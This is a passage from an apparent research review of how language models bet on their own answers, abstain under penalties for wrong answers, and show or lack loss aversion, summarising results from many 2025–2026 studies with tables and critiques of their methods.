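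These results don't show how the same models would bet, because withdrawing an answer takes it back and declining a bet doesn't. The published scores imply that only DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash got any of the trick questions right, so Sonnet bet on all six of its wrong answers, even though it was the best of the 20 models at withdrawing its errors.

### Bets against a model's stated beliefs

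Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' bets with the models' own probabilities. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small.

The first test checked whether the models could work out a sensible bet. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. At 25%, heads is too cheap, so a model maximising its expected money should bet all $100 on heads. With logarithmic utility, it should bet $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models gave the best bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral gave the best bet when maximising expected money and came within about $20 of it with logarithmic utility. Llama chose the right side but the wrong amounts, and Gemma chose the wrong side in two of the four cases.

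The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers obtained each model's probability both as verbal confidence and as log-probability confidence. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

At best, a model placed 79% of its bets on the side its own probability favoured. The GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time, which is worse than chance. When the instructions specified logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal amount than a bet of zero would have been. For instance, a model that should bet $20 on "yes" but bets $20 on "no" is $40 away from the ideal, while a model that doesn't bet is $20 away.

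Seeing the market's probability may have changed the models' estimates, but this can't easily explain bets on the wrong side. Suppose a model estimates that an event is 70% likely and then sees that the market's probability is 45%. It might sensibly lower its estimate to 55%, but should still bet on "yes", with less money.

A more likely explanation is that the models bet on the probable outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model assigns an event a 30% chance and the market assigns it 20%, the model should bet on "yes", even though it rates "no" as more likely. A model that always bets on the outcome it rates more likely will bet on "no". It will make this mistake often if its probabilities are usually closer to 50% than the market's. The coin test wouldn't catch the mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely and a model could pass by always betting against the market's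 favourite.

The prompt may have contributed too. The sample Pal and colleagues publish contains one worked example, in which the trader bets on "yes", and some models may have copied it. That would fit the finding that each model chose the same side about 90% of the time whether it was maximising expected money or logarithmic utility. The models were fairly consistent in how they bet, but their bets didn't match the probabilities they had given earlier.

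A second test involved no odds, so misunderstood odds can't explain its results. The models were given 400 trivia questions and told to use a search tool only if they were unsure of the answer. Most models searched less when they were more confident, but the relationship was only moderate. Mistral's searches were almost unrelated to its stated confidence, as were Llama's to its log-probability confidence. The scoring allowed each model its own threshold for "unsure", so a cautious model wasn't penalized for searching often, as long as it searched most when it was least confident.

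In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found much closer agreement between models' probabilities and their choices. They offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a series of nine contracts to write a piece of code. A model earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would fail about half of them.

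The models' choices were close to what a rational bettor would do given the models' own estimates. But every model remained overconfident after nine contracts, which led many to accept work they couldn't do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a model with perfect foresight would.

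Two differences between the experiments could explain why their results disagree. A contract that pays or costs $1 is much easier to judge than a market bet, since the model only has to determine whether it is more likely to succeed than fail. Barkan and colleagues also asked for both the estimate and the decision at each contract and kept earlier contracts in the conversation, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for the probability and the bet in separate conversations. A model that has just written "80%" may accept the contract partly because accepting is consistent with that estimate.

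But as Sonnet 3.5 gained experience, the share of contracts it accepted fell a lot while its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion. Sonnet may instead have become less confident after several failures but kept writing high numbers out of habit. If so, its choices reflected its confidence better than its estimates did, and a λ calculated from those estimates would be too high.

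The models made these choices before attempting the task, when they had no answer to judge, so the choices are only indirect evidence about post-decision wagering. Still, the results suggest that models can match their choices to their stated confidence when the payoffs are simple.

### Confidence and readiness to commit

A model's bets may match its stated confidence because both reflect how likely the model is to keep an answer, so the match doesn't show that either predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026) tested this possibility with eight models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and another version of Qwen 3 235B reasoned first.

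The model answered a question and rated its confidence with no information about the next step. Later it was shown its answer again and had to either commit to showing it to an imaginary user or abstain by saying "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the earlier rating predicted the decision to commit with how well it predicted whether the answer was correct.

Verbal confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, with an area under the ROC curve that was 0.16 higher on average. For log-probability confidence, there was no reliable difference between the two.

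The gap between how well confidence predicts a model's decisions and how well it predicts correctness is not surprising by itself, even if the ratings are genuine estimates of the chance of being right. If a model commits to every answer it is at least 70% sure of and declines the rest, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. But it can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers held with 90% confidence are wrong and some held with 50% confidence are right.

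Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that log-probability confidence could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, log-probabilities were the best available predictor of correctness. The remainder of the rating still predicted whether the model would commit, with a median ROC area of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was correct, at 0.49. If the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, this remainder should have been mostly noise and should not have predicted commitment.

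Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before it had seen the choice between committing and abstaining. A simple classifier could use this activity to predict the decision with an ROC area of 0.94, while the best equivalent figure for predicting correctness was about 0.66. Shifting the activity in a direction associated with low verbal confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran had removed the part of that direction shared with log-probability confidence.

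Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence is mainly a sign of readiness to commit. But a model that is overconfident about chemistry will rate its chemistry answers highly and commit to them, and neither its ratings nor its decisions will track correctness. Log-probabilities might not reveal this overconfidence. The results are therefore compatible with models that commit according to their confidence but often overestimate the reliability of their answers. Kumaran accepts that verbal confidence can still count as a form of confidence even when it matches the truth poorly.

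The model had nothing to win or lose by committing to an answer in this experiment, so it was not betting. But a bet is also a decision about whether to stand by an answer, so the same readiness to commit could affect it. A model's stakes might then closely match its verbal confidence even if they were of little use for predicting which answers are right. The choices in Barkan and colleagues' experiment could have matched the models' estimates for this reason.

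Readiness to commit would also be harder to correct for than ordinary caution. Signal detection theory can account for a model that is equally cautious about every answer. But if readiness varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, the model will bet high on one answer and low on another that is just as likely to be right. Type 2 d′ will then fall, as it may have done for Fleming and Dolan's participants, and will understate how well the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

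Comparing the bets with log-probabilities as well as verbal confidence can help detect this, but mainly in models that answer without reasoning first. When a model reasons at length, much of its uncertainty may arise during the reasoning, and one option can have nearly all the probability by the time the model writes its answer. Kumaran could compare the two measures in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and verbal confidence predicted correctness better in four of them.

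## What models do when wrong answers cost more

When abstaining scores zero, a language model that answers a question is betting that it is right. To maximise its expected score, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty ratio, k, is 1, 91% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 100. A loss-averse model would abstain more often than that.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models abstain more as the penalty for wrong answers rises. Their test, RiskEval, covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions written by experts). Each model saw the scoring rule, answered or abstained,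 and stated its confidence as a number. The penalty rose in steps to 100 points, and nothing else in the prompt changed.

The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On HLE, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 69% over all penalties and 67% over penalties of 10 or more, while Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89% in both cases. Confidence should stay the same, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't change the chance of making one. But the models' choices barely changed either, and they kept answering most questions even when one mistake would cancel out 100 right answers.

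Wang and colleagues compared each choice with what the model should have done given its own stated confidence. They also calculated how each model would have scored if an outside rule had withdrawn every answer whose stated confidence was below k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. The results here are for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + k to make different penalties comparable, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

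| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Choices that matched the rule | Score from the model's own choices | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, HLE | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano, HLE | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HLE | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | 86% | 16% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA | 68% | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |

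GPT-5-nano is the clearest case. On GPQA, it answered practically every question, even though it needed to be at least 91% sure and was usually much less sure. The researchers say the models generally almost never abstained. That may be too strong for GPT-5-mini, since the figures are consistent with it abstaining on up to a quarter of the HLE questions.

They conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The results support the claim about failing to act better than the claim that the information is useful. A program that ignored confidence and abstained on every HLE question would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models at these penalties, even with the rule. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 because its confidence was so low that the rule withdrew nearly all its answers. Gemini 3 Flash gained less because it was very confident in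 many wrong answers, which the rule therefore kept.

The rule can also lower a model's score. On the school maths problems, GPT-5-nano was right almost every time, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%. The rule withdrew answers that were mostly correct, which lowered the model's score slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425 averaged over all penalties.

The prompt may partly explain why the models answered so much. It asked for their "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring rule. In a second version, the researchers also told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference. But the second version still asked for a best answer and left the models to work out how much confidence was enough at each penalty.

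Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its underlying probability of being right, but this is a weak defence of the choices on HLE. GPT-5-nano would have needed an underlying confidence above 91% to justify answering, yet it stated about 50% confidence in those answers, and most of them were wrong.

### When a blind guess is worth making

Models can also make the opposite mistake and abstain when they should answer. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 for both mistakes, using four-option questions from GPQA, medical licensing exams and MMLU, a general knowledge test. A blind guess on these questions is right 25% of the time. The prompt asked the model to score as high as possible and presented answering and refusing as equal choices, which gave refusal more prominence than the RiskEval prompt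 did.

Refusing always scored zero. In two of the four main settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4. In the other two, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost only 1, so even a blind guess was worth making. There were also two extreme settings, one where right answers earned nothing and one where wrong answers lost nothing. These are the shares of GPQA questions that three of the models refused.

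| Points for right / wrong | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | Always refuse | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| +1 / −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| +1 / 0 | Always answer | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The models refused more often when wrong answers lost more points, but the increase was far too small. GPT-4o's scores imply that it was right on only about 52% of these questions when it had to answer them all, yet it refused just 6% when each wrong answer lost 8 points. It lost an average of 3.2 points per question, when it could have scored zero by refusing everything. In the three settings where it should always have answered, it refused a few questions.

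*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found, in a later version, that the models could calculate the expected score but rarely did so while working on a science question. Of 100 samples of their written reasoning, only four included the calculation, all correctly, and the other 96 relied on intuition. When the researchers kept the payoffs but replaced the science questions with a choice of four boxes, one of which held a prize, 95 out of 100 samples included the calculation. The models declined to open a box at least 93% of the time when opening one was a bad bet, and at most 8% of the time when it was a good one.

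Splitting the task into separate steps helped. The model answered the question in one conversation and rated its confidence in that answer in another. In a third, it was shown the answer, the rating and the payoffs, and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 points, the six models' average score on GPQA improved from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely changed the score (−3.43). Two reasoning models from early 2025 also needed the separate steps. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from −1.74 to −0.52, and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23.

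Some of this gain came from models refusing more often overall, which helps when the penalty for a wrong answer is large but lowers scores when it is small. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, the separate steps cut GPT-4o mini's GPQA score from 32% of the maximum to 14%.

GPT-4o's results are better evidence that the steps made a model respond to the payoffs. Its score in that generous setting hardly changed, while its score with a penalty of 8 rose from −3.21 to −0.05. With a penalty of 4, its score rose only from −1.41 to −1.12. GPT-4o probably refused nearly everything at the higher penalty and answered most questions at the lower one. This would happen if it usually rated its confidence at about 85%, which is above the 80% it needed to answer with a penalty of 4 but below the 89% it needed with a penalty of 8. Dai and Wang found that models tend to repeat the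 same few numbers when they rate their confidence. A model that does this can apply the rule perfectly and still switch abruptly from answering to refusing when the penalty changes.

### Putting the threshold in the question

Instead of leaving a model to work out the threshold, an examiner could state it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the usual threshold formula in reverse. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

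Their proposal is a response to how people usually test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only help a model's score. This gives developers who want high scores a reason to build models that always answer, which may be why the models in RiskEval kept answering when the penalty for mistakes became high.

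Kalai and colleagues point out that when exams penalize wrong answers, as India's JEE does, examiners announce the scoring in advance. If the penalty is secret, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty. If the examiner states a confidence target t, the best policy is to answer whenever confidence exceeds t, whatever the target is. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such targets to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, because special tests of hallucination influence developers less.

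With a stated target, the model doesn't have to do a calculation that it might otherwise skip. But the question becomes less useful for studying loss aversion, because the examiner has chosen the threshold and a model that follows it doesn't show how it weighs losses.

Developers can also train models to follow a confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty teaches a model only one threshold. TruthRL, for example, uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to 50% confidence. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The 2026 paper's method instead trains a single model to follow whatever target it receives, and the paper reports that this largely preserves the model's other abilities.

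### How well models follow a stated threshold

Even without such training, some models respond to stated thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 80B 1,000 four-option factual questions. At first the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the models' log-probability confidence and adjusted it to match their accuracy on a separate set of questions.

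Next, the models were allowed to abstain. In the prompt, they were urged to be careful and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would skip much better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when it was about 77% confident. Yet its accuracy rose only from 64% on all the questions to 69% on those it answered. If its answers would otherwise have been the same as before, about 60% of those it withheld would have been correct.

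Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold influenced its choices about as much as its confidence did. But it was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but by the time the threshold reached 46% it was already abstaining half the time. Setting aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was evenly split was

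1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both in percentage points. At 60% confidence this comes to only 10%. Even at 100% confidence it is 82%, so with a threshold of 90% GPT-4o would usually abstain on an answer it was certain of.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models implicitly give different weights to errors and unnecessary abstentions. If so, GPT-4o gave more weight to errors. But the prompt gave it another reason to abstain. Abstaining meant asking an "oracle" model for advice, which carried no penalty, and the prompt described the oracle as knowing all the correct answers. If the aim is to get the user the right answer, it might be sensible for a model to ask even when it is fairly sure.

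The wording of the prompt also mattered. The prompt that made GPT-4o so cautious had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them got Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one that got it to abstain on every question. Gemma's results therefore show that it can follow a threshold with the right wording, but not how it would respond to a typical request.

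They also tried to change Gemma's confidence directly by adjusting its internal activity. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any adjustment, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. They see this as evidence that confidence causes abstention. The experiment does show that the activity they adjusted controls abstention, but they identified it by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where the preference was weak. The adjustment may therefore have changed Gemma's tendency to abstain as well as its confidence that it was right.

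In July 2026, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues reported more extreme caution in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model that can read images. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, they asked it which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, and it was right 92.2% of the time. They then showed it its answer and told it to abstain unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, adding that abstaining would disappoint the user. It abstained on 87.7% of trials.

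The model chose very well which answers to keep, since 99.95% of them were correct. On 91.6% of trials, its choice matched that of a simple rule that kept the answers with the highest log-probability confidence. But 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also correct, so it was far from applying a 60% threshold. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, which sets a penalty of 1.5 points for a 60% target, the model would have earned about 0.12 points per trial, compared with 0.80 for committing to every answer.

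The researchers chose the 60% figure because it made the model commit to some answers and abstain on others, and they wanted to study which ones it kept. In preliminary tests, more permissive prompts made the model commit to nearly every answer, and stricter ones made it abstain nearly every time. The 87.7% therefore depends heavily on the prompt they chose and is poor evidence of how cautious the model is in general.

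### Rewarding abstention and describing danger

Announced payoffs seem to have more effect when abstaining earns points. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions about obscure facts when given no special instructions and 56% when given this prompt.

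Other things changed besides the payoffs, although Zong and colleagues found in separate tests that the reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the three parts. A prompt with no numbers, which told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, had an even larger effect. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

Zong and colleagues regard this as excessive abstention. For Llama it clearly was, but GPT-5 mini was right on 78% of the questions it still answered, and would have averaged a good score of 0.45 points per question under the payoffs in the other prompt. When the prompt did state those payoffs, the model was right on 64.5% of its answers and averaged 0.34, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. The payoffs appear to have had a large effect here, but the model still answered too often to maximize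 its score.

Servajean and Servajean made models choose between two answers, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, with no option to abstain. The prompt described one of the answers as high-risk, without using numbers. In all three tasks, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer, whichever answer that was. Its criterion, which would be 0 if it had no preference, was always at least 0.6 from zero, toward the safer answer.

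On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-5's d′ was above 3. If positive and negative sentences were equally common, a criterion of 0.6 would mean it needed odds of at least 6 to 1, or 86% confidence, before giving the risky answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium also shifted in most cases. The experiment shows that the models moved in the right direction, but we can't tell whether 86% was too high or too low because the prompt didn't specify how bad a mistake would be.

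### Why the same model can look reckless and timid

GPT-4o refused too few questions in one of these experiments and too many in another. It refused 6% of Wu and colleagues' science questions when it needed to be 89% sure, and 57% of Kumaran and colleagues' factual questions when the prompt asked it to be careful. The science questions were harder for it, so it should have refused a larger share of them. Answer format may have contributed to the difference, because GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering the science questions but answered the factual ones with a single number. But the two prompts also asked for different things.

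To respond correctly to a penalty of 8 points, a model has to estimate its confidence, work out that it needs to be 89% sure, and compare its confidence with that threshold. Stating the threshold removes the need to calculate it. A warning about danger doesn't require a particular threshold, so any shift towards the safer answer counts as a success. The experiment with boxes supports this explanation, because the models did the calculation when they didn't also have to answer a question and judge their confidence in it. The gains from splitting the task into separate conversations support it too.

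The experiments also measure success differently. Kumaran and colleagues' main finding is that models abstain on the answers they are least confident about, while RiskEval found that models don't become more selective as the penalty rises. A model that used its confidence but ignored the payoffs, for example by answering whenever it was more than 50% confident, would produce both results.

This doesn't explain everything, because Gemma was given a threshold and mostly ignored it until the researchers reworded the prompt, while GPT-5 mini was given only payoffs and abstained on 44% of questions. How readily a model abstains seems to depend much more on how strongly the prompt suggests abstaining than on the numbers in it.

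### Loss aversion or its opposite

A loss-averse model should need more confidence to answer than the payoffs alone require, whatever the penalty. The models in RiskEval needed far less. Suppose GPT-5-nano answers when it is 68% confident, or at odds of about 2 to 1. Its λ (the weight it gives to losses relative to gains) can then be at most about 0.2 if the penalty is 10 points, and at most about 0.02 if the penalty is 100. Indifference to losses shouldn't become ten times as strong because the penalty is ten times as large. More likely, the penalty didn't affect whether the model answered.

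Some of the refusals in Wu and colleagues' experiment look like loss aversion. When a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, a model that refuses must have a λ above 1.3, even if it has no idea which option is right. When a right answer earns 8 points, its λ must be above 2.7. But the same models answered far too often when wrong answers carried large penalties, which implies a λ below 1. Loss aversion also can't explain why they refused 1% or 2% of questions when wrong answers lost no points.

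No single λ fits this pattern, but a threshold that moves too little as the payoffs change would produce it. An experimenter who used only the generous payoffs would conclude that the models were loss averse, and one who used only the harsh payoffs would conclude the opposite.

The caution of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in Kumaran's two studies looks more like loss aversion, because both models withheld answers that they should have given under the stated threshold. But neither model could lose points. A general tendency to abstain, like the bias towards refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in people, would have the same effect. These experiments didn't vary the size of the loss, which would be necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

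The closest thing to loss aversion is in a model's reasoning quoted by Wu and colleagues. The model was 95% confident and stood to gain 1 point if right or lose 8 if wrong. Answering would have earned it 0.55 points on average, but it refused, reasoning that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. A bettor who weighed the probabilities correctly would refuse only with a λ of about 2.4 or more, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people. But the model never multiplied the gain and the loss by their probabilities, so it may have refused just because 8 is larger than 1.

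## Whether language models are loss averse when the odds are given

When a model declines to bet on its own answer, it may have low confidence in the answer or be avoiding a possible loss. If a prompt instead offers a fair coin toss to win £6 or lose £5, the model doesn't have to estimate its chance of winning, so a refusal is better evidence of how it treats losses.

Measuring loss aversion requires a mixed gamble, one with both a possible gain and a possible loss. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so it does not affect a choice between two gains. In a choice between two losses, λ multiplies the value of both options without changing which one the model should prefer.

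### Estimating λ from accepted and refused gambles

The simplest method is to fix the gain and raise the loss until the model refuses. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used coin tosses in which the model could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Suppose a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5. Its λ must then be between 6/5 (1.2) and 6/4 (1.5), and Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint, 1.35.

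On this scale, a model with no loss aversion has a λ of 1.1 or 0.93 rather than exactly 1. It accepts a loss of $5 and is indifferent between accepting and refusing a loss of $6. Its λ is 1.1 if it refuses the $6 loss, and 0.93 if it accepts that loss but refuses $7. Neither score is evidence that the model weighs gains and losses differently.

Another method uses many combinations of gains and losses. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted a logistic curve to a model's decisions about even gambles with a gain G and a loss L:

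P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁G + b₂L))

Here λ is −b₂/b₁, and b₀ measures any fixed tendency to accept or refuse. Suppose b₁ is 4, b₂ is −4 and b₀ is −6. The model then has a λ of 1, but it usually accepts a toss only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $1.50. It would accept 88% of tosses that win $6 or lose $4, and only 12% of those that win $6 or lose $5. Yechiam and Tarabeih's method would usually give this model a λ of 1.35, because it counts the fixed reluctance in b₀ as loss aversion.

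A third method fits the value curves of prospect theory, which allow each extra pound to matter less than the one before. λ is then the weight of a loss of one unit of money, such as £1, and the weight of a larger loss also depends on how the curves bend.

### Estimates for recent models

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used value curves to estimate λ for nine models. They ran each model 30 times, with 30 mixed gambles per run and amounts from 20 pence to £12. They told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study and asked it to select the option it would prefer. Each prompt offered a choice between one gamble and a guaranteed £0. The last column below gives λ/(1 + λ), the confidence above which a model with that λ should bet high on its own answers at even odds.

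| Model | λ | Predicted betting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Most of these values are far below Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people, and the highest and lowest are the least reliable. Across all the gambles, including some with no possible loss, Llama 4 Maverick gambled 32% of the time when gambling had the higher expected value and 23% of the time when it had the lower. GPT-4o mini gambled 54% of the time even when gambling had the lower expected value. These results look more like general tendencies to refuse or accept gambles than like effects of how the models weight losses. None of the value curves fitted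 Maverick's choices well.

For the other models, a λ slightly above 1 may only reflect how they handle ties. When gambling and not gambling had the same expected value, every model except GPT-4o mini usually took the sure option. A model that always picks the option with the higher expected value, and takes the sure option in a tie, will seem very slightly loss averse. In a second experiment, about buying shares before a news announcement, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 followed this rule almost perfectly in most conditions. The fitted λ was usually about 1.11, but Marks and Vollberg rightly declined to interpret these fits, because any value just above 1 would produce the same choices.

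The way the gambles were presented also affected λ for one of the two models tested in more detail. Kimi K2.5 had a λ of 1.07 when given one gamble at a time, 1.18 when its earlier answers were in the prompt, and 1.28 when given all the gambles in one list. (These estimates also use gambles without mixed outcomes, so they differ slightly from the table.) GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.01 and 1.04.

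Tak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its reasoning mode turned on. With a neutral prompt, they found little evidence of loss aversion, which implies a λ near 1. When they prompted the model to feel afraid, it refused every gamble, so they couldn't calculate λ. They also tried to induce fear by adjusting the model's internal activity. This mainly changed b₀, so the model required some extra gain before it would accept any loss.

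An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, seems more loss averse when given a neutral prompt. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) gave it gambles with amounts from 20 to 200, repeating each 100 times, and estimated a λ of 1.54. When the prompt gave the model the identity of a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, λ fell to 0.80 in both cases. These values would put the betting threshold at 0.61 with the neutral prompt and 0.44 with either identity.

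Both estimates are weak. The design had only one mixed gamble for each of seven amounts, so λ depends on very few choices. Corazzini and colleagues interpret 1.54 as meaning that a gain had to be about one and a half times the loss, but in their fitted curves a gain of x has a value of x^1.062 and a loss of x has a weight of 1.54 times x^0.932. If the curves apply to the amounts as stated, a loss of 20 weighs about 1.04 times as much as an equal gain, and a loss of 100 only 0.85 times as much. The model would then have been close to neutral, or even have favoured gains, over the range they tested. With the two identities, the three parameters for losses came out at exactly 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70 each time, which may mean that the fit hit preset limits.

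Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people, but their gambles can't measure the loss-aversion parameter λ because every choice was between two gains or two losses, such as losing 3,500 for certain or taking an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The prompt described both options and asked for A or B, sometimes with an explanation, and each model answered each version ten times. The fitted values of λ were 1,000 for GPT-5.1, 0.01 for GPT-4.1 and 66 for the people. Ge and colleagues explain why such values are unreliable, and their main analysis instead compares how consistently a model chooses among losses and among gains. A model can be more consistent about losses without giving them extra weight, so this comparison doesn't measure loss aversion either.

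Their results do suggest why λ is near 1 in many recent models. A model that multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results has a λ of 1. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, chose much as if they were maximising expected winnings, with little difference between gains and losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were much less consistent, and even the order of the options affected their choices. By comparing related versions of open models, Ge and colleagues traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

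### Telling a model how people gamble

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether a model's λ changes when it reads about other people's choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment that used the six coin tosses with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of $2 to $7. In one version, most people were loss averse, and 60% refused to risk $5. In the other, people sought gains, and 65% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. The models then decided whether to accept each toss, with 100 runs for each version.

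| People described in the prompt | λ of GPT-4o | λ of Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averse, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss averse, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain seeking, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Qwen seems to have copied the majority's choices. Half of the loss-averse people accepted a possible loss of $3 and most refused $4, and a model that accepts $3 and refuses $4 gets a λ of 1.75. Most of the gain-seeking people accepted $6 and refused $7, which gives a λ of 0.93. GPT-4o changed less. It isn't clear that the description of gain seekers made either model favour gains, because a neutral model can score anywhere from 0.93 to 1.1, depending on how it treats the toss with equal amounts.

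The number of participants made almost no difference, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying. A model that used the experiment to learn about people in general should have given less weight to a result from 43 participants than to one from 10,583. But other people's choices don't change the value of a coin toss, so a model that only calculated that value would have ignored both reports.

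In another experiment, the models read the summary of a real meta-analysis of loss aversion in people before deciding about similar tosses. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79 after reading a summary that reported an average of 1.96, and 1.04 after reading one that reported 1.07. Qwen's λ was 1.17 and 1.05, respectively. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 and 1.08. When it read no paper, its λ was 1.09, almost exactly what a neutral model that refuses ties would score.

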